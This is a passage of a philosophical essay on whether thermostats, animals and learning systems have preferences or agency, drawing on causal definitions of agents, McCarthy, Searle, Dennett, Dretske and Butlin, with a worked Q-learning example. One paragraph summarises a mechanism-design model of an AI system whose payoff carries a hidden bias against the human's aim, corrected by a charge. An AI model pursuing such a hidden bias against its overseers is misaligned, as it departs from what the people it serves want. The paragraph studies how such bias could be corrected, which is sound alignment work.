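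Adding more hardware to the system doesn't make a thermostat pass this test. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that anything is trivially an agent if every outcome satisfies its goal equally, much as a reward of zero fits any behaviour. They call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs in at least some circumstances. They prove that parts whose rules never respond to changes elsewhere cannot together form a non-trivial agent, as long as the description of the whole preserves the information the whole acts on. A switch, a heater and some wiring are all parts of this kind, but a designer does respond to such changes.

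### Whether this moves the preference to the designer

The larger system may pass the test only because it includes a person with preferences. The designer is the only part of it that would respond to the rewiring.

The procedure also checks whether an effect is a goal or only a means to one, and this check makes the worry worse. Suppose we add the manufacturer's sales to the graph. If warm rooms no longer affected sales, the company probably wouldn't redesign its thermostats to suit the new heaters. The room temperature would then count as a means and the sales as the goal. So the thermostat alone fails the test, and once we include the process that created it, the goal we find may not be a room at 20 °C.

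The objection, then, seems right for the thermostat, but it works less well for things that nobody designed. In the comments on Zachary Kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which summarises the paper, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from the people who designed it. But evolution has no wishes for a reflex to inherit. Its history can explain why the reflex suits the body it is in without anyone having wanted that result.

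In his critique of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objects that most people think of agents as physical systems. One can treat a thermostat and its design history as a single object that extends through time, but he suspects most readers would find this highly counterintuitive. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think it is an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

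Both verdicts are useful. The creation process explains why the thermostat's switching suits an ordinary heater. Someone who wants to predict what will happen after an electrician makes a mistake needs to consider only the thermostat, since the designers won't be there to correct the mistake.

The thermostat fails this test, which confirms the earlier doubt about whether the outcome plays any part in how the device works now. But anyone who thinks a minimal preference requires only the right pattern of switching can still say the thermostat has one.

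### Habits, chicks and fruit flies

A test that excluded most animals would be too strict for most purposes. Carey also asked about an ant's decision to fight for its queen, and Everitt gave the same answer as for the reflex. He would call a system a "proper agent" only if it is an agent in itself and doesn't merely inherit its agency. Humans qualify because we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but he thought the ant probably wouldn't quite.

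Psychologists who study animal learning use almost the same test. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, they count an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive to changes both in whether it causes its consequences and in how much those consequences are worth. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the standard experiments. In one, an animal learns to press a lever for food, then presses less once the experimenter starts delivering the food whether or not it presses. In the other, the animal learns one action for each of two foods and then eats its fill of one. If it was acting for the sake of the food, it should now do less of the action that brings that food.

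Habits fail both tests, so the same animal may pass for one action and fail for another. It seems better to judge each behaviour separately than to give a single verdict on the whole animal. People have habits too, and nobody concludes from this that people are not agents. Failures are also harder to interpret than successes. *Stimulus control of habits* warns that calling an action a habit because it did not change relies on a null result, and an experiment can easily miss a small effect.

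Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, changed the effects of an even more basic action, walking. He put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick whenever the chick moved. For half of them, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so a chick that walked a metre towards it got half a metre closer. For the others, the cup moved twice as far as the chick, so a chick that walked a metre towards it ended up a metre further away, and could reach it only by walking away from it. The first group performed well, but the second did not.

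It would be odd to conclude that a hungry chick walking towards food has no interest in the food. Step 2 of the procedure draws an arrow if any change would alter the policy, and leaves it out only if no change would. Chicks cope badly with the one reversal tested in the runway, but they might still adapt to many others. The thermostat's failure is more conclusive, because we know its whole rule and can see that no change to the heater would alter that rule.

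Passing the test does not require a large brain either. *Wings of Change* describes experiments in which a meter measures which way a flying fruit fly is trying to turn, and the researchers link heat to one direction. Flies can learn from the heat which way to turn.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, treat adaptation as a matter of degree and suggest measuring how quickly and how effectively a system adapts, and to which changes. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. On their view, a human is more of an agent than a fish, and a fish is more of an agent than a thermostat. This fits the evidence from animals better than a yes-or-no test, although it leaves open how much adaptation is enough to make a system an agent.

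### How much depends on the choice of variables

The procedure starts from variables that someone has already chosen, so its verdicts are relative to a reference frame. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds the thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not. What counts as a decision depends on which of these we include:

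| Variables in the graph | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | blueprint | correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | thermometer | correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

None of these is a mistake. If people measured temperature on a different scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint and the factory would build a different thermometer. A graph that leaves out the blueprint shows only that the thermometer would have been different, so the thermometer itself is labelled a decision. A thermostat would get the same label in a graph that left out its design but allowed for changes made before it was built. The label would then mean that somebody decided to make the thermostat that way.

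The result also depends on how much detail the graph includes. In one common design for learning systems, a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor* uses those predictions to pick an action. If the graph includes both, the procedure finds two agents, one whose goal is high predictions and one whose goal is accurate predictions. Neither has the reward as its goal. If the graph leaves out the critic, the procedure finds a single agent whose goal is the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a simple one-step case, that this coarser description faithfully summarizes the detailed one. Kenton said in the forum discussion that he expects the presence of some agency to survive such simplifications, though the number of agents may not. The procedure also wrongly merges a human and a robot helper into one agent if they have the same goal.

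Carey's deeper objection was that we must know what counts as a policy before we can ask whether it has changed. A thermostat could record whether the room gets warmer or cooler each time it switches the heater on, and reverse its rule after three results in a row that are the opposite of what the rule assumes. If its policy is the rule it currently follows, this thermostat adapts to the rewired heater and passes the test without help from its designers. But its policy could also be defined as the complete program, including the instruction to reverse. That program never changes, so under this definition the thermostat has not adapted.

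Everitt answered that repetition provides a natural division between policy and adaptation. If a system faces the same situation repeatedly, its policy is the mapping from information to action within one round, and adaptation is the change in that mapping between rounds. The self-reversing thermostat then passes, because it responds differently to a cold room after a few failures. This division works well for mice in mazes but less well for people, who, as Leventov points out, can change their policy in response to a single event. Someone whose bank card stops working may start carrying cash the same afternoon, and it isn't clear where one round ends and the next begins.

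Carey concluded that the definition is more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them in practice. Everitt largely agreed that nobody can yet run a program that lists all the agents in an environment. He thought the work was valuable mainly because someone could run the experiment in principle, which forces people to state their assumptions. This is enough for the thermostat, since we hardly need to run the experiment to know the result. When we can't predict how a system would respond, we learn from a thought experiment only what we would have to find out.

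### Functional agency

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on this definition in a paper about AI programs that work with people and with each other. They say that a system has *functional agency* if it meets three conditions:

- *action generation*: it can produce actions that serve some objective, based on information from its environment;
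- *outcome model*: it can represent how actions are related to outcomes;
- *adaptation*: when that relationship changes, it can change its behaviour in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

On this account, the thermostat has a simple, reactive form of action generation but neither of the other abilities. The knowledge that heaters warm rooms is implicit in its design, and its thresholds are fixed. By contrast, some advanced robotic grippers adjust their grasp when a finger becomes less responsive.

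Miehling and colleagues describe functional agency as a spectrum, and their comparison of systems puts the thermostat at the bottom, but they also say that the definition excludes it. The two statements are compatible if the spectrum begins only once a system meets all three conditions. The thermostat would then have one ingredient of functional agency, which is not enough to place it on the spectrum.

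Requiring that the change in behaviour serve a goal improves the informal version of the test. If the rewired machine drew too much current and blew a fuse, the thermostat would act differently afterwards, but not for the sake of any goal. Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. For Miehling and colleagues, functional agency is autonomy over means, not ends, so a system can have it even if someone else chose its objective. The owner's choice of 20 °C is therefore not what disqualifies a thermostat.

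An outcome model is inside the system, so this definition is no longer purely about behaviour. The model and the behaviour may be closely linked, since MacDermott and colleagues announce a result showing that a system must have a causal model to adapt. The condition is hard to apply to the self-reversing thermostat, because its entire model of the world could be a single bit that records whether the machine heats or cools.

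## Whether preferences must be mental states

The self-reversing thermostat has a bit that changes when its machine stops heating and starts cooling. Whether that bit is a belief about the machine depends on what counts as a belief, and the same question arises for preferences. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that even an ordinary thermostat, without that bit, could have beliefs and a goal.

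### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy (1979) argues in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that describing a machine in mental terms is *legitimate* if the description expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps us understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair it. Mental descriptions are most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we hardly know.

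McCarthy's thermostat works like ours but has a wider band. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, its own beliefs, or even whether the heat is on. He admits that nobody needs this description to understand thermostats, and says he defends it partly to provoke people who think such talk is sloppy.

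He gives criteria for judging a whole set of beliefs and goals together, rather than defining belief as a kind of physical state. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, and should come from observation or follow from other beliefs. The system should do what it believes will achieve its goals. Fewer beliefs are better if they account for the behaviour equally well, so a stone gets none. The thermostat meets these criteria, although it does no reasoning. Describing it by its beliefs and goals also has one small advantage over a wiring diagram, because the same description fits thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways.

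It is less clear that the description is legitimate by McCarthy's own standard. If a woman believes that her room is too cold, we can expect her to put on a jumper, shut the window or ring the landlord, depending on what else she believes and wants. If a thermostat "believes" the same thing, we can expect it to switch on the heater. We can infer from either description that its subject will tend to warm the room, but we learn far more from the one about the woman.

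Poole and Mackworth also describe a thermostat's beliefs differently from McCarthy. Their "belief states" record only whether the heater is on, which McCarthy says the thermostat has no opinion about, so no belief appears in both accounts.

### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) attacks what he calls *strong AI*, the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He argues that a science of the mind has to distinguish minds from thermostats and livers, so strong AI can't be one if McCarthy is right that thermostats have beliefs. The distinction also has to lie in the systems themselves, because otherwise anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. Searle adds that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, and that a "hunk of metal on the wall" isn't a candidate for having them.

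He says he is asserting this without argument. He takes it as a fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and considers any theory that denies this false.

Searle argues for a related claim, that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with a set of English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. He gets so good at following them that his written answers pass for a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer that runs the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either. The symbols mean something only to the people who send in the questions and read the answers.

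This is a contrast between meaning that a system has itself and meaning that its users lend it. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, and Searle thinks we find this natural because our tools are extensions of our purposes. Nanay (2006) puts the contrast in the usual terms: our intentionality is *intrinsic*, while a computer's is *derived* from the programmer's. Applied to the thermostat, this means that the owner prefers a room at 20 °C and the device merely serves that preference. (The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a system could come to have meanings of its own by learning, but our thermostat doesn't learn.)

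### The replies of McCarthy and Dennett

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, fairly replies that he never said all machinery has beliefs. He had written in 1979 that most machines *capable of solving problems* seem to have beliefs, and Searle extended this to most of the machines in the room, including the light switch. McCarthy would ascribe beliefs to a system only where this is the best way to express what someone knows about it. For example, a child told that holding a candle under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot" learns how to turn off the furnace, using ideas she already has about people.

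But this doesn't meet Searle's main demand. An engineer would express the same knowledge by saying that a warm sensor breaks a contact. If having beliefs depends on how someone's knowledge is best expressed, the thermostat has beliefs for the child but not for the engineer, which is what Searle meant by a distinction in the eye of the beholder.

McCarthy also compares the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system if every collection were empty or had one member, but a number system that left out 0 and 1 would be a bad one. The comparison is good but incomplete. We accept 0 as a number because most of the rules for other numbers still hold for it, so whether we should accept the thermostat's states as beliefs depends on how many of the rules for beliefs hold for them. One rule that holds is that beliefs can be wrong, since the candle can make the thermostat wrong.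 But beliefs also combine to produce new ones, and the thermostat's three beliefs never produce a fourth.

In a later draft, McCarthy (1983) prefers to consider mental qualities one at a time, because a yes-or-no test for having a mind would include so many human qualities that every machine would fail it. We would then lose whatever we could learn about machines from our everyday understanding of people. This is a good reason to allow mental descriptions of machines, but it doesn't show that they are literally true.

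Dennett replies by attacking the idea that our own meanings are of a special kind. According to Nanay, the usual way to defend computers is to argue that their intentionality isn't derived. Dennett accepts that it is, and argues that ours is too. He describes a soft-drink machine built to detect American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama and puts it to use there because it also accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. The state that used to mean "quarter" now means the local coin, and accepting a real quarter counts as a mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks human meanings depend in the same way on what our states are for, and that natural selection settled this just as engineers settled it for the machine.

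He acknowledges that it seems strange for our meanings to derive from genes, which don't literally mean or want anything. He answers that selection can favour a design because of what it does, without any mind having thought of the reason.

On Dennett's view, a device's purpose can be its own even if someone gave it that purpose. That seems right, since where a thing got a property is a different question from whether it has it. But this removes only one objection to the claim that a thermostat has preferences. A device with a purpose might still be much too simple to have them.

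### Short cryptograms

In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) argues that few devices are like the soft-drink machine, which fits two descriptions equally well, and that such cases arise only where the problem has some symmetry. If they were common, we would learn very little by describing devices in terms of beliefs and goals. McCarthy compares interpreting a machine to breaking a cipher. A codebreaker looks for a cipher and a message that together produce the encrypted text. She can seldom prove that her solution is the only one, but it is rare to find two sensible solutions unless the text is very short.

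The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out roughly how short. A text usually has only one solution once it is longer than

log₂(number of possible keys) ÷ (redundancy of the language in bits per letter).

A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, and log₂ 26! is about 88. English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so 28 letters are usually enough.

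McCarthy offers an exception as a puzzle. The sentence *Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit* ("The prisoner is dead, he said nothing") has 30 letters, and its cipher text has a second solution. He doesn't give it, but *m* occurs only once in the sentence and *f* not at all, so a different key turns *mort* ("dead") into *fort* ("strong") without changing the rest of the message.

The thermostat is like a very short text. Its table has six entries, each of which leaves the heater on or off, so six bits specify its whole policy. No description of a goal and some beliefs is much shorter than that. McCarthy's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a thermostat to have a single interpretation, and he claims only that "reasonably elaborate" robots will have one.

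Even for an elaborate robot, though, Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse reading fits the behavior as well as the ordinary reading does. It reverses both the system's goal and its competence, and it fits anything with a policy. McCarthy's criteria exclude it by requiring the system to do what it believes will achieve its goals. That requirement is sensible, but it is one of the normative assumptions that observers have to supply, and it isn't enough if the interpreter may choose the system's beliefs freely.

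### The same dispute about people

Economists face a similar question about people. One tradition, going back to Samuelson, treats preferences as summaries of choice. In 2008 Gul and Pesendorfer defended a strong form of this view, arguing that economic models contain no claims about the brain, so evidence from neuroscience can't refute them. On this view, an economist can predict what shoppers will buy without settling any question in psychology.

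If preferences are only summaries of choices, they can't explain those choices. If "she prefers tea" means only that she picks tea, it can't be the reason she picks it. People also have preferences about things they never choose. A football fan prefers that her team win, though the result isn't up to her, and a record of her choices might not show this preference. Hausman, like Dietrich and List, holds that preferences are mental states that help explain choices. He thinks of them as comparative evaluations, in which a person weighs everything that matters to her about the options.

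Hausman's main objection to the first view is that a choice reveals a preference only if we know what the chooser believes. Romeo drinks poison because he believes Juliet is dead. He doesn't prefer death to a life with her, although an observer who knew she was only asleep might think so. A defender of revealed preference can reply that Romeo's options were really death and a life without Juliet. But that describes the options as Romeo saw them, so it still depends on his beliefs.

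What would the thermostat have to believe? Its three beliefs are all about the room. None of them is about what the heater does, and a preference for warmth leads to heating only in a system that takes heaters to warm rooms. Suppose we supply the missing belief ourselves, and assume that the device always acts sensibly on what it believes:

| It wants a room | It believes that the heater | In a cold room | In a hot room |
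|---|---|---|---|
| close to 20 °C | warms the room | on | off |
| far from 20 °C | cools the room | on | off |
| close to 20 °C | cools the room | off | on |
| far from 20 °C | warms the room | off | on |

The actual thermostat's switching fits both of the first two rows, so it narrows the goal and belief to two possible pairs but doesn't show which pair is right. In the second row the device plans perfectly well but is mistaken about heaters, so this is not the perverse reading. Calling the room "too cold" doesn't help, because "too" already assumes the goal we are trying to find.

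We naturally choose the first row because it makes the belief true. But no observation led the ordinary thermostat to that belief or could change it, so we are reporting what its designer believed.

The self-reversing thermostat gives us better evidence. Suppose its bit is set for a machine that cools, and the machine warms the room three times in a row. The bit changes, and the device begins to run the machine in cold rooms. According to the second row, the device has observed the machine warming a room and concluded that it cools rooms. That breaks McCarthy's rule that beliefs should follow sensibly from observation. So a single bit that responds to evidence is enough to rule out an interpretation that ordinary switching could not, however long we observed it.

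### Three readings of AI preferences

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply the economists' approach to AI systems in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that devises rules, such as those of an auction, for people whose preferences are private. An auctioneer can raise money without knowing how bidders' brains produce their bids, and Bergemann and colleagues hope to shape the behaviour of AI systems in a similar way.

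In their examples, an AI system chooses a number *a*, which the human wants to match some fact about the world, θ. The human's payoff is −(*a* − θ)². The system's payoff is −(*a* − θ − *b*)², where *b* is a bias that the human may not know. Left alone, the system picks θ + *b*. If the designer did know *b*, she could charge the system 2*b* for each unit of *a*. It would then maximise

−(*a* − θ − *b*)² − 2*ba*,

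which is highest at *a* = θ, so the charge would cancel the bias exactly.

Bergemann and colleagues offer three ways to understand the preferences in such formulas. On the *literal* reading, a system's preferences are whatever its training reinforced. On the *metaphorical* reading, they summarise the system's stable choices without implying anything about mental states. As evidence that this reading fits some current systems, they cite one study in which GPT's choices often passed standard consistency tests and another in which larger language models made more transitive choices, though they note that these preferences can depend on the prompt. On the *normative* reading, maximising a preference is a standard of coherence, which they expect strong systems competing in markets to meet.

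None of these readings treats preferences as mental states, as Hausman does. Even the literal reading is about what training did to a system, and training can reinforce a pattern of behaviour in a system that does not evaluate anything.

The metaphorical reading also seems too weak for the theory's purpose. The charge of 2*b* works only if the system responds to it. A formula could summarise every choice the system has made so far and still fail to predict its choices once the designer introduces the charge. The thermostat's switching fits a payoff that is highest around 20 °C, but no charge for heating would make it switch at a different temperature. A designer of incentives therefore needs a preference that keeps guiding the system when the incentives change, but it doesn't have to be a mental state in any stronger sense. Guala's hermit crabs showed such a preference when they traded electric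 shocks against the quality of a shell.

### When we can't do without the ascription

The philosopher Christian List, who argued jointly with Dietrich that people's preferences are as real as electrons, makes a similar argument about machines in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He agrees with Dennett that we should ask whether beliefs and goals explain a system well. But he treats a good explanation as evidence that the system is an agent, not as all there is to being one, much as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive rather than the ability itself. If we can't explain a system well without attributing beliefs and goals to it, that is evidence that it really has them, just as the success of theories that include gravity is evidence for gravity.

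The thermostat provides little evidence of this kind, because a mechanical explanation works just as well and may be simpler. List says the same of a chess computer, because one can describe it as a fixed rule that assigns a move to every position. This second claim is more doubtful, since the easiest way to state the rule is that the program plays whichever move it scores highest. List concedes in a note that someone who needs the score to state the rule may not have eliminated the goal from the explanation.

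A harder question is who must find the explanation indispensable. List suggests that a system could qualify if it were so complex that other explanations were practically infeasible, but what is feasible depends partly on us. McCarthy gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when we have its complete code, and he says they all concern limits on our ability to acquire and use knowledge. For example, we often can't observe the program's current state, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly. A faster computer would remove some of these limits without changing the program.

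List's argument is stronger if "indispensable" means that other explanations would miss something even if we could compute them. Dennett's Martians could compute everything the stockbroker did but still missed a pattern in it. If only a goal captures a pattern like that in a machine's behaviour, the evidence for that goal doesn't depend on how fast anyone can calculate.

Searle accepts part of this reasoning. He thinks we attribute mental states to apes and dogs because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because they are made of similar stuff to us. He says it would also be rational to attribute mental states to a robot that behaved just like a person, but only until we found out that it ran on a program. List rejects this last step. A true account of a voter's neurons doesn't make it false that she voted for the party she preferred, so a true account of a machine's circuits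 shouldn't rule out that the machine has goals.

List seems to be right that two levels of description can both be true. But he defends a state that plays the role of a belief or a desire, whereas Searle requires a system with the same power to produce mental states as a brain, and gives no test for that power that we could apply to an unfamiliar machine. So someone who says that preferences must be mental states should say which of these she means. An explanation in terms of goals can be good evidence that a system has a state of the kind List defends, without settling whether it has the power Searle requires.

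### Prediction, design, blame and welfare

In his draft *Review of three books by Daniel Dennett*, McCarthy (1989) remarks that Searle makes no claims about what computers can't do and says only that what they do doesn't count as having beliefs. Two people could therefore agree about everything a machine will do and still disagree about whether it has preferences. Anyone who only wants to predict the machine can ignore this disagreement. The child with the candle, for example, gets the right result whether or not the thermostat thinks.

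Designing or repairing a system doesn't require it to have a mind, but it does require a description that corresponds to the system's parts. When McCarthy found the upstairs of his house too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. In fact a valve had stuck, so the system couldn't shut off the hot water. Unlike a summary of the house's temperatures, the mental vocabulary helped locate the fault because it distinguished a false belief from an inability to act, which would involve different components.

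Blame requires much more than a minimal preference. McCarthy thought that a theory of moral judgment for machines would have to include statements such as "it believed the action would harm someone" and at least one moral principle. No machine had such beliefs in 1979, and he doubted that people should build machines that could be judged morally, even once they were able to. List also holds that responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought, which apes largely lack even though they make choices.

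It is less clear that blame requires mental states in Searle's sense. List cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who argues that corporations act freely and are morally responsible for what they do. A corporation has no brain of its own, but its members do, so someone who sides with Searle can say that the blame belongs to them. If our thermostat failed and the pipes froze, we would blame whoever made or installed it.

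The mental reading of preferences matters most for welfare. Hausman denies that getting what you prefer is the same as being better off, even for people, since they can be mistaken about what is good for them or prefer something for another person's sake. He thinks preferences are at best evidence of what is good for someone. They can be evidence of that only if there is someone for whom things can go well or badly.

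List treats agency and experience as separate questions, because he thinks a system could in principle meet all his conditions for agency without experiencing anything. So evidence that a machine has goals is not by itself evidence that it minds failing to reach them. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare always depends on experience, and some tie it to the satisfaction of desires instead. But the latter mean desires that matter to whoever has them, and the fact that a thermostat switches the heating on and off at set temperatures gives us no reason to think anything matters to it. If an open window keeps the room at 16 °C, the thermostat fails to reach its goal but is no worse off.

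## Whether learning and planning make a goal the system's own

The thermostat's owner chose 20 °C, and an engineer arranged for a cold room to switch the heater on, so neither the goal nor the means came from the thermostat itself. Searle thought that a machine's meanings always come from people. Fred Dretske argued that a system can acquire meanings of its own by learning, and that nothing it does counts as an action until it has.

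### A bird, a rat and a garage door

The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's theory as three conditions. For a type of output to be an action:

1. some type of internal state in the system must correlate with a feature of the environment;
2. the system must learn to produce the output when it is in that state;
3. this learning must happen partly because the state correlates with the feature.

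Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at red pellets and finds that they taste good, so a connection forms between this state and pecking. The third condition holds because the connection would not have formed if the state had occurred at random. For Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and he is willing to call it a belief that they are there.

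The thermostat meets only the first condition. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain that the curve of its metal strip indicates the temperature, and that an engineer wired the strip into the circuit for that reason. The thermostat learned nothing, so it meets neither the second condition nor the third.

They illustrate the difference with a friend's garage door that opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The heat bent a strip, which closed a circuit and started the motor. Dretske calls this the *triggering cause*. It doesn't explain why someone connected a thermostat to the door, perhaps to let the dog out in warm weather or as a joke. That reason is the *structuring cause*, and for a thermostat it always involves somebody's beliefs and goals. For a rat that gets food by pressing a lever while a light is on, the structuring cause is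 the rat's own history. Pressing produced food only when the light was on, so the brain state that indicates the light came to cause pressing.

Dretske has a similar account of desire. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, reports that Dretske identifies a basic desire for some result with the tendency to build such connections when a movement produces that result. The rat's desire for food is then its tendency to repeat whatever brought food. The thermostat has no desire for warmth on this account, because a warm room never strengthens or weakens any connection inside it.

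Ludwig thinks the theory fails because a belief rarely leads to one kind of movement. Someone who believes that you have insulted her may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else she believes and wants, so it is hard to see how learning could have tied her belief to any particular behaviour. He also points out that, on Dretske's account, a state acquires its meaning only once it already controls behaviour, which is too late for the meaning to explain the control. These objections are strong against a theory of how reasons cause human behaviour, but weaker against the contrast between the rat and the thermostat, because the rat's own successes still shaped its wiring and the thermostat's did not.

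### Why design should not count

Butlin reports that Dennett asked in 1991 why learning has to establish the connection, when evolution or design could establish it too. The easy answer is that if evolution or design were enough, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin calls this answer unsatisfying. It doesn't help someone who is trying to find out whether a thermostat is an agent.

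Butlin suggests that a better answer might start from Russell and Norvig's idea of autonomy, meaning a degree of independence from what the designers knew. A thermostat is only as good as its engineer's assumptions about heaters, whereas a learner can correct wrong assumptions. But this seems a better reason to value the ability to keep learning than to require that a system learned in the past. Butlin accepts that the requirement needs more defence than he gives it.

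Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske concluded from this that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, arguing that an artificial thing cannot be a product of learning, although he had discussed learning in neural networks a few years earlier. A reply, *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), distinguishes a system's acquiring an internal state from that state's acquiring a meaning. Engineers could build in a state that is bound to acquire its meaning later.

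Suppose a thermostat leaves the factory with a connection that turns on the heating when the reading is cold, and a mechanism that removes any connection that fails to warm the room. The connection is still there after a winter because it worked in this house. Dretske wanted the system's own history to explain its wiring, and here it does, even though an engineer made the connection. So the important question seems to be whether the results of a system's behaviour can change its wiring, not who wired it first.

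### An image classifier that meets the conditions

Butlin himself objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it gives each category a probability for an image, and an algorithm compares this output with the correct label and adjusts the network. Eventually, some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda". Training preserved this causal link because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't pursue any goal. Like a heart, it performs a function without being an agent.

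Butlin argues that AlexNet lacks any influence over its own future, since the next image is the same whether it answers "panda" or "penguin". In reinforcement learning, a system's output affects its next input, and the feedback is a reward that doesn't show what the best output would have been. To do well, the system has to learn how to reach situations where more reward is available. Butlin calls this *instrumental behaviour*, meaning that the system produces an output because that output contributes to good performance over a whole episode, for example by making a later reward possible.

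Under his full definition, an agent produces some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning. This process must also be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and that the function of the process is to promote a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction.

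This rules out image classifiers as agents, and Butlin says it generally rules out programs for "bandit" problems too. Such a program learns which of several slot machines pays best, but pulling a lever doesn't change the situation it faces next. Dretske's bird is then a doubtful case. If pecking a red pellet brings a pleasant taste at once and doesn't affect what the bird meets next, the bird has solved a problem much like the slot machines. The rat is a clearer case of an agent, since pressing a lever isn't pleasant in itself and only brings food within reach.

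Instrumental behaviour is good evidence of a goal, because something has to connect the early step to the later result. But it seems too much to require of every system with a preference. It would be strange if a bird's preference for red pellets depended on whether the bird showed instrumental behaviour.

### A thermostat that learns to heat before dawn

Suppose we replace our thermostat with one that learns. Every day before dawn the house is cold, and the device can heat or wait. Heating gives a reward of −1, because it uses fuel, and leads to a warm house at breakfast, which gives a reward of 10. Waiting gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An engineer chose these rewards but did not program in the fact that heating leads to a warm house.

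The device uses *Q-learning*, the method behind a program that Butlin discusses, which reached human-level scores on Atari games. For each action it stores an estimate, *Q*, of the total reward that will follow. After each action, it updates the estimate:

new *Q* = old *Q* + 0.5 × (reward + 0.9 × value of the next state − old *Q*)

The 0.5 is the *learning rate*, which sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The 0.9 is the *discount*, which makes a reward count for slightly less if it comes a step later. The value of the next state is the estimate for the best action available there. All the estimates start at 0.

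The first time the device heats, the warm house still has an estimated value of 0, so only the cost registers:

0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = −0.5

Then breakfast comes, and the reward of 10 raises the estimate for the warm house to 5. The second time the device heats, some of that value passes back to the earlier step:

−0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.5) = 1.5

| Mornings with heating | Value of heating | Value of the warm house |
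|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3.63 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 9.38 |
| In the long run | 8 | 10 |

The value of heating tends to 8 because −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The value of waiting tends to 1.

After the early dip to −0.5 in the estimate for heating, a device that always took the action with the highest estimate would wait every morning from then on, since the estimate for waiting is still 0 or more. Q-learning therefore needs some exploration, which means occasionally taking an action that looks worse. Here one more morning of heating is enough, because it raises the estimate for heating to 1.5, which is higher than the estimate for waiting can ever reach.

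If the discount were 0, only immediate reward would count, so the value of heating would tend to −1 and the device would learn to wait. With any discount above 0.2, heating is the better choice. The device thus learns to heat before dawn because a warm house follows, which is what Butlin means by instrumental behaviour.

But learning has made only part of the goal the device's own. The device learned to prefer heating before dawn from its own experience, without anyone telling it to. The reward of 10 for a warm breakfast expresses the engineer's preference, and no amount of Q-learning would change that reward.

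### The same behaviour with a different history

Now suppose that a second thermostat learns by copying the first. Its training set pairs the input "cold, before dawn" with the correct output "heat", and it learns the pairing the way AlexNet learned to label pictures of pandas. The two devices behave identically every morning. Butlin holds that only the first is an agent, because nothing in the second one's training depended on what heating led to. He also wouldn't count a robot as an agent if it followed an efficient route through a maze that a programmer had worked out in advance. Observing behavior alone wouldn't reveal these differences, so anyone applying his test needs to know how the system came about.

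Butlin also counts a system as an agent after its engineers have switched learning off, since its outputs still result from the right kind of process. Kenton and colleagues count such a system as an agent only when it is considered together with its training.

Butlin looks to a system's history because he thinks it can set a standard of success. A heart is supposed to pump blood because earlier hearts survived by pumping it. But an effect can help a thing persist without being its function. A leaking gas hose may go unmended because its fumes overcome every repairer, but nobody thinks the leak is for harming repairers. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Butlin argues that learning from feedback creates functions, as natural selection does, and that some kinds of learning give a whole system a goal.

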